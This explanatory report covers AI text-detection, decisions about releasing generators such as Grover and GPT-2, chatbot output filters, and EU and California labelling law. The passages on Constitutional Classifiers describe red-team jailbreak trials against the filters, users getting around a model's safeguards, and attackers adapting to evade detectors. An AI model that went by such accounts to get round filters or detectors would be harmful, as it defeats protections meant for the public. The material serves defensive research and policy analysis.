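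The team that built the defence had not built the generator and could not withhold it, because the design software was already public. They withheld information about the weakness instead. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains that the team followed a rule from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until a fix is in use. They began in late 2023, worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published in October 2025, after the industry had widely adopted the patches.

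Even then, they did not publish everything. A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard level. Researchers who want access must state their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS may declassify material once the risk has passed, and may hand it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently. Horvitz believes *Science* is the first leading journal to endorse such an arrangement for hazardous information.

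The scheme hinders science because outsiders cannot freely check the 97% figure. The experts Microsoft consulted disagreed about this, and some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce the work and build on it. The patches will also become outdated as design software improves. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) compares screening tools to other software that needs continual updates.

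### Output filters in chatbots

A chatbot's provider can put a classifier between the model and the user. This output filter blocks answers that contain, for example, instructions for making a chemical weapon. Like the DNA screen, it classifies content by what it could do, not by who made it. The provider doesn't need to detect whether a machine wrote the answer, because it already knows that its own model did.

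The filter runs on the provider's servers. Unlike a detector for material found online, it checks every answer in full, before anyone has edited it, together with the request that led to it. The provider can also update the filter at any time without anyone else's cooperation. But, like a watermark, it does not cover copies of a model that people run themselves.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers, describe a system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They built it as follows:

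1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for instance, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. They had a language model write many requests and answers for each item on the list, then varied the wording, style and language.
3. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second reads an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through.

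The training data came from a generator, as it did for Grover's detector, but the examples were labeled harmful or harmless instead of machine-written or human-written.

In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information, a version of Claude without filters provided it 86% of the time, and a version with filters did so 4.4% of the time. The filters raised the share of ordinary user requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. Determined people did better than the artificial attempts suggest. In a public trial in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of a challenge after several days.

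Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a system that needs less computing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage uses numbers that Claude already computes internally while it writes, so it adds almost no work. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. As a hypothetical example, if the first stage adds 0.5% to the model's computing and passes one exchange in 40 to a classifier that adds 20% when it runs, the average total is 0.5% + 20%/40, or 1%. Anthropic puts the real system's extra computing at about 1%.

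The new system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across all kinds of forbidden questions. Its level of protection is hard to compare directly with that of the system tested in 2025 because the tests differed, but it clearly costs less and wrongly refuses fewer requests.

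Like Grover's detector, the first stage computes its score from a language model's hidden states, but it uses those of the model writing the answer. Access to the generator's internals seems to have mattered more here than it did for detecting machine-written text, mainly because it allows every answer to be checked with little extra computation. A separate detector of harmful text would have to process each answer from scratch.

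Base rates affect filters too. Suppose 100 requests in a million are for forbidden help, and a filter stops 95 of them while refusing 0.05% of the rest. It wrongly refuses about 500 harmless requests, so only 16% of its refusals are justified. A detector with that record would be unacceptable in a school, but it may be acceptable as a filter, because an unjustified refusal wastes a little of a user's time, while an answer that helps someone make a weapon could lead to deaths.

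The trade-off is worse if users cannot tell that a filter has affected their request. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a long safety document, but a researcher whose request triggered the safeguard would have noticed only a worse answer. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible.

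### Anthropic's pause on new releases

According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, users seem to have got around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the model's release. The US government, citing national security, then ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It is unclear whether the workarounds led to the order. Anthropic could comply at once because customers had only used the models through its service, whereas NVIDIA could not have recalled StyleGAN3 after publishing the code.

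On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's existing models remain on sale.

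Amodei argues in the essay that the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. By that reasoning, filters that were good enough for one model can be inadequate for a more capable successor. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests may be adequate for a model that provides little more information than a textbook, but not for one that could guide a novice through every step.

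## Whether a working detector justifies releasing the generator

An output filter protects the public only while the provider controls the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter, and defenders have to detect its output wherever it appears. The Grover team published the model's weights anyway, partly because the generator was also a good detector.

### The argument for releasing Grover

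In The Gradient, Zellers gave three reasons for the release. Research prototypes like Grover were not yet very dangerous, other people could easily replicate them, and research on defences needed the weights. Together with the finding that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, these reasons suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Serious adversaries can build such a model anyway.
2. Defenders need the generator to detect its articles well.
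3. Defenders who have the generator will use it.
4. Release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
5. Detecting machine-written articles reduces the harm they do.

Zellers wrote mostly about replication and what defenders need. But a detector helps only if someone runs it and the articles it catches would have done harm, so the argument for release depends just as much on those premises.

Zellers also thought Grover couldn't do significant damage, because its articles were too easy to detect and steering it took too much human work. If so, publishing it would have been fairly safe even without a detector. But that reasoning doesn't apply to a later generator that writes better and needs less supervision.

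### How the two models came out

In June 2019 the Grover team published its code and the weights of the smaller models. Researchers had to apply for the largest, Grover-Mega, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers called this process far from ideal, because checking each applicant took time and the Grover team had made up the rules itself. On 17 September the team let anyone download Grover-Mega. Other groups had released large language models by then, and the team saw little harm in the release because Grover was expensive to run and already had a public online demonstration. The comparison with the demonstration is weak because the team could not withdraw the weights as it could a website.

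OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019.

| Month | Size of the model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes and a word-counting detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | The detector based on RoBERTa |

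OpenAI also made agreements with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the standard agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues published in outline, a partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. The partner had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

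The GPT-2 release is not really an example of the argument for releasing Grover. OpenAI published a detector alongside the final model but did not consider it accurate enough to work alone. It gave other reasons for going ahead, namely that it had found no strong evidence of misuse and that the largest model seemed only slightly more convincing than the one before. In a Cornell survey, people gave text by the 1.5-billion-parameter model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model.

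Solaiman and colleagues also replied to the Grover team. They agreed that releasing generators can help defenders, but pointed out that it also makes misuse possible and that "defenses are not impenetrable". OpenAI likewise admitted that publishing its own detector would help researchers study detection but also help adversaries evade it.

### Whether adversaries can build the model anyway

Grover cost about $35,000 to build, which a government or a large company could easily afford. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, copied GPT-2 without OpenAI's weights and published their version in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

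Not every attacker has a government's resources, however. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into curious or ideological people with few skills, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. They expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman conceded that some of the actors with the most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own, but still thought withholding it was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond.

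Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but not to produce it. Publication makes the most difference to these people. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A model's weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train one, while a new scientific idea may help a capable laboratory that had not thought of it.

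Even a state-backed operation can benefit from model weights that someone else has published. According to Recorded Future, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, reportedly helped pay for the CopyCop network's language-model servers, but the network probably ran Meta's published weights on them. An adversary able to build its own model may therefore still download one, because downloading is cheaper.

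Building a competitive model has also become more expensive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, roughly 170 times the cost of Grover. By late 2026 the premise was easier to defend if restated as the claim that adversaries can download a similar model from somebody else.

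The delay before they can do so is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the benchmark score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the most advanced laboratories' lead could be longer.

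For fake news, the delay is probably even shorter than three months, because these indexes measure general ability and CopyCop produced its articles with a much weaker model. A company that withholds its newest generator does little to stop people writing ordinary propaganda, because older open models are good enough. Withholding a model matters more when only the most capable models can do the harm.

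A short delay can still help defenders. Pangram's detector took about two months or more to recover after GPT-5.4 came out, so three months might be enough to prepare a text detector. But three months would have been far too short for the makers of DNA screening software, who were still improving their tools more than a year after researchers found the weakness in them.

Relying on other people's releases to justify one's own is also somewhat circular. The Grover team cited them in September 2019, and any developer could do the same today. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this consideration aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good test for a shared rule, but it is less helpful to a laboratory estimating what its own release will change. If a similar model is already public, the release will change little. A developer releasing what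 would be the best open-weight model cannot make this argument, because nobody can yet download anything as good.

### What defenders need and what they use

The evidence from GPT-2 counts against the premise that defenders need the generator. RoBERTa cannot write articles, yet it detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of similar size did, and its training as a detector required only labelled samples.

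However, samples from the original model do not show what an attacker could train it to write. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. The model picked up each ideology relatively quickly, and Grover then failed to identify most of its output as machine-generated. Research like this requires weights that people can train further, but a laboratory can share them with chosen researchers under an agreement, as the Grover team did for the first three months.

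Zellers considered a compromise in which researchers could query a model without seeing its weights, but expected it either to fail to prevent misuse or to hamper research. That objection to an interface is reasonable, but it does not apply to lending the weights, which has other problems. Negotiations are slow, researchers outside well-known institutions may find it harder to get access, and each additional partner could leak the model. If each of 30 teams had a 1% chance of leaking it, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%.

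Whether defenders will use a generator depends on who they are. Researchers used Grover, for instance to test detection of fake Amazon reviews and to compare machine authorship with falsehood. Large platforms may have less use for a generator. Solaiman and colleagues found that when these companies describe their work against abuse, they consistently emphasise signals other than a post's content, such as its timing and the accounts connected to it.

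Platforms could still benefit indirectly by adopting methods that researchers had developed with the generator. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and is among the most likely to develop a defence on its own. Platforms are the organisations best placed to scan everyone's articles, but they therefore need another laboratory's weights less than others do.

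### Three laboratories

To compare how much release helps each side, suppose three laboratories have built the same fake-news generator. The first publishes the weights. The second keeps the weights private but publishes several hundred thousand sample articles. The third publishes neither, but lets outsiders submit articles to its detector.

| What the laboratory offers | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Can the laboratory withdraw it? |
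|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unlimited samples, and the ability to retrain the model as an attacker might | A working generator without a filter, watermark or output record | No |
| Sample articles | Training examples for a detector | Little, unless they use the articles to train their own model | No |
| A detector to query | Verdicts without any training or expertise | Information about how the detector judges their articles | Yes |

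For text, releasing sample articles instead of the generator seems to offer the best balance. The samples give detector builders most of what they need but are of little use to attackers, who can't choose the subjects. OpenAI took roughly this approach with its largest model between May and November 2019, except that it also had research partners.

The samples are of limited use, though, if nobody outside the laboratory has the generator. Nobody else can publish its articles, so a detector that recognises only that generator has nothing to detect. The detector becomes useful if the weights leak, if an adversary builds a similar generator, or if it also works on other models. Detectors often work on closely related models, but much less reliably on unrelated ones.

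A laboratory that offers its detector to the public faces a problem that Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. The more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can circumvent it. Publishing a trained detector exposes it the most, followed by letting anyone query it almost without limit. A detector works best when adversaries know nothing about it, but most journalists and fact-checkers cannot use a detector kept that secret.

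Leibowicz and her co-authors spoke with ten people from the media, civil society and industry about the dilemma of how widely to share detectors, and concluded that no single approach was best. A few forensic experts examining a video that could affect millions of lives can keep their tools secret, but a service for the general public cannot. Google still opened its SynthID detector to the public, while OpenAI restricted access to its own.

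The risk is substantial when an attacker can keep trying, as in the contest Ren and colleagues ran. A laboratory that runs its own detector can at least limit queries and close suspicious accounts, but it loses this protection if it publishes the generator's weights, because an attacker can build a detector from them as the Grover team did.

A rough calculation shows how much better detection has to become to make up for extra misuse. Let A be the number of machine-written propaganda articles, d the share of them that a detector catches, and u the share of readers whose platforms run it. If every article that reaches readers does the same harm, and platforms block every article they catch, then

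harm is proportional to A × (1 − u × d)

Suppose defenders would catch 60% of machine-generated fake news articles without access to the generator and 90% with it. If every platform runs the detector, release cuts the share of these articles that reaches readers from 40% to 10%, so it reduces harm unless it more than quadruples the number of articles. If the platforms that run the detector reach only half of all readers, the share falls from 70% to 55%, and a 27% increase in articles cancels the benefit.

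The result also depends on what the laboratory would otherwise have done. Suppose sample articles alone would have let defenders catch 85%. Publishing the weights then raises detection by only five percentage points. If every platform ran the detector, a 50% increase in articles would cancel this gain. If the detector covered only half the readers, an increase of less than 5% would be enough. Anyone arguing fairly for publishing the weights has to compare that with publishing samples, not only with publishing nothing.

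### Why lessons from software flaws may not carry over

Much of the debate in 2019 drew on ideas from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and later publish the details. OpenAI described staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's name for this practice. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected to OpenAI's caution, saying that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own language model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

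Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the comparison holds. They propose a framework for judging whether a publication does more to help attackers cause harm or to help defenders prevent it. The factors include whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, and how easily defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, could improve an attack.

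Defenders, too, might have learned the same things without the publication, or might be unable to use them. Their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to deploy everywhere. The balance between the two sides matters more when the possible harm is more serious.

The table applies the main questions to software flaws and to fake news by a generator like Grover.

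| Question | Software flaw | Machine-written fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments would, but many smaller groups would not |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | A detector that catches many articles, though attackers can adapt |
| How does the defence spread? | Often through automatic updates | Each platform has to run the detector and act on the results |
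| Would defenders have the knowledge anyway? | Often not, if it concerns one hidden flaw among many | Probably, if they are large technology companies |

Publishing a vulnerability can cause harm even in the security field. In 2003 a computer security researcher described how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its rooms. The only simple, complete remedy was to replace the whole system, so owners all over the world had to change locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing a uranium centrifuge design helps countries build bombs without helping others protect themselves.

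Shevlane and Dafoe place AI between these cases and software. AI often imitates people, so it exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In their example, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update cannot change that. A detector might recognise the cloned voice, but somebody would have to monitor private calls and deal with false alarms.

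They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse overall in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. They base this judgment on general properties of the two fields, since the framework does not quantify its factors. The framework also leaves out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth.

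By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, fake news on large platforms is easier to defend against than a cloned voice on the phone, because a few companies control the main routes to readers and each can impose a detector centrally. They found a worse obstacle in the Grover team's results: articles that had already got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. A software patch, by contrast, keeps working after attackers have studied it.

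### Harm that detection does not prevent

Even if every platform ran an excellent detector, it would reduce the harm from fake news only to the extent that machine authorship caused that harm. The CopyCop stories that attracted attention were mostly written by people, and many machine-written articles on real news sites are accurate.

Some fakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models considerably increase the risk of people making sexual images of someone without consent, and that defending against this seems hard. A label saying a machine made the picture would not undo the humiliation. A detector also doesn't help where nobody runs it, as on most phone calls. This may be why Meta withheld Voicebox.

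The best reply is that detection can deter misuse. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that adversaries may abandon a technique that is easy to detect, because the risk is no longer worth taking or because platforms shut them down too quickly. Detection has to lead to a penalty for this to work, and penalties are harder to justify now that many honest newspapers publish machine-written text.

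A penalty is easier to justify when a supposedly independent commenter's hundreds of posts all come from one generator. This case is closer to Zelikman's main worry about GPT-2 than to the Grover team's. Zelikman feared that masses of short comments would create a false impression of public support.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk. This is the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older software. They propose six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse:

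1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An assessment of whether to release a generator should include existing defences. For example, a filter that stops fraudulent emails may work whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a new generator may add less risk than its fluent writing suggests. Defences against fake news include the checks that platforms make on accounts and the fact that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets.

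Paired detectors are relevant to the fifth step, where Kapoor and colleagues cite Grover as an example of an open model that can improve defences. The value of such a detector depends on what other detectors are available. In 2019, Grover's was one of very few. A company that publishes a text generator today adds less by including a detector, because commercial detectors already recognise most ordinary machine text. They will also catch much of the new generator's output, at least once their developers have had time to adapt them.

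When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of them incomplete. They said that these six were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to show that open models increased the risk. The six studies are also insufficient to show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues add that the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

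More basically, the comparison changes with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Each new model may add only a little risk to what the previous one made possible, but the total keeps rising. If every release increased the harm by 5%, the harm would more than double after 15 releases, even if no single developer added much.

OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 shows how the choice of comparison can make a new model's gain in credibility look small. OpenAI compared the credibility of its largest model with that of the 774-million-parameter model, which it had itself released three months earlier, and found a rise of 0.19 points. Compared with the 355-million-parameter model released in May, the rise was 0.84 points. The harm from GPT-2 seems to have been slight, so the choice of comparison may not have mattered, but it could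 matter a great deal for a more dangerous model.

The *International AI Safety Report* recommends deciding in advance how much total risk is tolerable and measuring each release against that level. Better defences can keep the added risk low even as models improve. A paired detector can be one of these defences if it remains accurate on text from the new model, not only on text from older ones.

### What to publish, when and to whom

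A laboratory has more choices than publishing everything or nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort them by content, timing and distribution. A laboratory can publish a paper, code, training data, weights or a finished program. It can publish immediately, on a fixed date, in stages, or after an event such as another group's release. It can give access to everyone, to approved applicants, or to a trusted group of researchers.

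The right choice depends partly on the kind of hazard. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a program that anyone can use a product hazard, because it helps people with few skills. Code and weights are a data hazard, because they help people with some technical ability. Drawing attention to a harmful use is also a hazard, since adversaries may not have thought of it. By this classification, Grover's website posed a greater risk from unskilled users than its weights did, but the weights mattered more for anyone who wanted to alter the model or run it unobserved.

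Efforts to limit access face what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the slow drip problem. Research advances gradually, so there is rarely an obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. Some groups may also publish when others hold back. But access can't be withdrawn once it is given, so even a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

A laboratory that is unsure about the balance therefore has reason to start with steps that it can reverse or that help attackers least. It could give detector builders samples before releasing the generator, as NVIDIA did with StyleGAN3, and share the weights only with researchers who need to retrain the model. It could then test the detector on altered versions of the generator, under realistic conditions, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

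Zellers also wanted shared rules that would discourage researchers from releasing attacks without defences. One suggestion was to let reviewers study a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the larger one. Under such a rule, a detector would be a minimum requirement for release, and the reviewers would still have to judge whether it was enough. No such review system existed in 2019, so both teams decided for themselves.

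## Laws that make detection a condition of release

In 2023 a group of researchers that included Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio proposed a legal requirement that anyone who wanted to offer a generator to the public first demonstrate a reliable detector for its output. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues restated the proposal in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), after the European Union had agreed on a similar rule. They wanted the public to be able to use the detector from the day of the generator's release, but without access to the detector's code.

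Unlike the argument for releasing Grover, the proposal does not treat a working detector as a sufficient reason to release a generator. A developer with an excellent detector might still have other reasons to withhold the generator.

### Why the developer should provide the detector

The argument starts from readers, who judge a text differently depending on where it came from. A teacher wants to know how much of an essay the student has understood, and a moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass campaign. Someone who gets written advice from a doctor may want to know whether the doctor checked it. A law can require publishers to label machine-made content, but dishonest publishers may not obey, so the group concluded that people need a detection tool they can use on anything they come across.

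In 2023 the group expected detectors that rely on the content alone to lose accuracy quickly as generators improved. Reliable detection would then depend on a feature of the generator, such as a watermark, that only the developer can add.

So far, this forecast has held up poorly for ordinary machine-generated text. The best detectors of late 2026 still caught nearly all of it without a watermark. But the proposal does not depend entirely on the forecast, because a developer can train a detector before releasing a model, while an outside company like Pangram may need weeks to adapt to a new one.

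The group wanted the law to set the goal and let developers choose the method. A developer could use a watermark, look for statistical traces, or keep a private record of everything the generator produced and search it. The tool would give a probability with a margin of error. It could return no verdict on very short texts and might mark suspicious passages in longer ones. Since readers rarely know which generator to suspect, a separate service would query the detectors for all widely used generators.

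The proposal did not set a maximum error rate. The group thought regulators should set one when interpreting the law, because the achievable rate changes as detectors and attacks improve. Developers would have to test their detectors on human and machine content not used to train them.

### Open weights, small developers and text

The rule is hardest to enforce for generators with public weights, because anyone who has a copy can remove the code that supports detection. In 2023 the group replied that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If those few complied at first release and their licences required modified versions to comply, many of those versions would. It added that the authorities would notice any open generator that became popular. It conceded that state-sponsored groups would ignore the law.

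In 2024 Knott and colleagues went further and recommended regulation to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable new models. People could then use those models only through services that can mark their output, though propagandists such as the CopyCop network have found weaker open models good enough. The regulation would also prevent outside researchers from retraining the newest models as an attacker might, unless the developers shared the weights with them.

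Small developers may struggle to fund a free public detector. The group suggested that these developers could build on open-source tools, and in 2024 it added that governments might cover some of the cost. This objection seems easier to answer than the one about open weights, because many small companies can share one detector.

Text is harder to watermark than images, and people often write it together with a machine. Knott and colleagues did not want a detector to flag a person's own text because a chatbot had tidied it up. They pointed out that a provider can see the user's requests, so it could leave out the watermark when the person did most of the work. An outside detector has only the finished text. They also wanted regulators to prioritize reducing false positives and to check whether some groups receive more of them than others.

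Knott and colleagues did not expect any of this to end the contest between detectors and those who evade them. They thought the evaders would sometimes be ahead, and that media companies should then tell users the usual checks were not working. Otherwise, users might take a missing label as proof that a person made the content.

They also addressed a weakness in the case for releasing Grover, which assumed that defenders would use the detector. They argued that social media companies have less reason than newspapers to care about being a trusted source, so the law should require these companies to run reliable detectors on everything people post. They recommended that platforms remove networks of accounts that use machine-made content for a common purpose, but only label such content when it comes from a single user.

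### The European Union's rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the type of content.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider must meet these obligations before it puts a system on the EU market, and a company based elsewhere must comply if people use its system's output in the EU. Detection is therefore formally a condition of release, but the provider does not have to demonstrate its detector to anyone first, which the 2023 proposal would have required. The provider tests its own methods, and the authorities can check them later.

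The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those that run on their provider's own general-purpose model.

The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, short sequences of letters or numbers, and output that only other machines will read. The Act also exempts standard editing. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists spelling and grammar correction as exempt, but not summaries, translations or paraphrases that change the style and meaning. A disaster victim could therefore post an unmarked plea for help after using a chatbot to correct it, but a plea translated by the chatbot would be marked if it was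 long enough.

The Act also differs from the 2023 proposal in whom it makes responsible. Knott's group wanted to regulate the few companies that develop the underlying models and exempt the many that build products on them. Article 50(2) applies to whoever provides the finished system, such as a chatbot. A laboratory that publishes only a model's weights, as the Grover team did, has no marking duty under this article, but a company that turns the weights into a product does. The difference matters a lot for an open model that hundreds of companies adapt, but little for ChatGPT, because OpenAI provides both the model and the product.

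Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use generators professionally to visibly label deepfakes and any machine-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not label the text if someone has properly reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Knott and colleagues opposed this exemption because a reviewer with a lot of machine-written text to check may start approving it without much thought.

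### What the code of practice asks of providers

The details of how to mark content are not in the Act but in a voluntary code, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Six independent experts wrote it for the Commission. Pedreschi, one of the researchers behind the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the working group on providers. According to the European Commission's page about the code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow it. Other companies have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

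| Content | Marks the provider has to add | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Digitally signed metadata and a watermark | The public, if the content may reach them |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Digitally signed metadata and a watermark | The public, if the content may reach them |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | A watermark | The provider may restrict access to approved experts |
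| Very short text | None | Nobody, since there is no mark to detect |

Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words, so the code covers most news articles but few comments or social media posts. Providers can restrict access to the detector for plain text because its results are less reliable, but they must still give access to journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, among others. OpenAI has restricted its text detector in this way.

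Under the Act, a detector like Grover's, which looks for unintended traces of machine generation, is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues call this forensic detection and write that it was not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the Act's requirements. Although the best forensic detectors are at least as accurate on unedited text as OpenAI's watermark detector, a watermark's false positive rate depends much less on who wrote the text, and a new generator can carry a watermark from its first day.

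The code does not allow a provider to rely only on a record of past outputs, a method that Knott and colleagues considered promising. A provider may keep such a record as a supplement, but must protect users' privacy and delete the stored output once it is no longer needed.

Providers must test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover texts of different lengths and subjects, ordinary changes such as paraphrasing and translation, and deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues require low error rates but do not say how low. Providers can use internal benchmarks until there are recognised ones. These requirements are very open to interpretation. For example, OpenAI's watermark seldom survives when someone changes a quarter of the words, and whether that is robust enough depends on what the authorities consider technically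 feasible.

A provider that signs the code has to replace a detector that works badly with one that is at least as good and still recognises older content. It cannot just withdraw the tool, as OpenAI did with its text classifier in 2023. If the provider stops offering a detector altogether, for instance because it is closing down, it has to give the tool to the authorities.

The code generally requires detection to be free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its tool is expensive to run. Journalists, researchers and regulators never have to pay. A provider can use a detector that another company built.

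Checking an image against several providers' tools is still slow because fact-checkers have to upload it by hand to each one, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Providers that sign the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common way of querying one another's tools, set up a shared service, or put a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use. A signpost leads to fewer false positives because people run one detector instead of twenty.

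The code does little about open-weight models. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers to build watermarking into their models but do not require it. Signatories must forbid users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source models they need only mention this as good practice in the documentation. After the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version instead softened the rules on model-level marking.

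### California's detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, required companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". They also had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of adding a visible one. A draft of the act also required the tool to check text, but the final version left text out.

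In October 2025 the state expanded the act through AB 853. From January 2027 the act will also cover large online platforms and sites that host generators, and from January 2028 it will cover makers of cameras and other recording devices.

The main duties for generator companies took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule. The chairs of the group that wrote the European code's rules for providers called the two regimes "aligned" in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The regimes are roughly aligned on pictures and sound, but not on text. Compliance started badly, with Gonzalez (2026) reporting on 18 August in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing.

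The legislature was already revising the act. SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that SB 1000 replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". It also removed the threshold of a million users, so the duty now applies to anyone who makes a generator that is publicly accessible in California. Small companies can meet the duty with a suitable third-party tool. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label.

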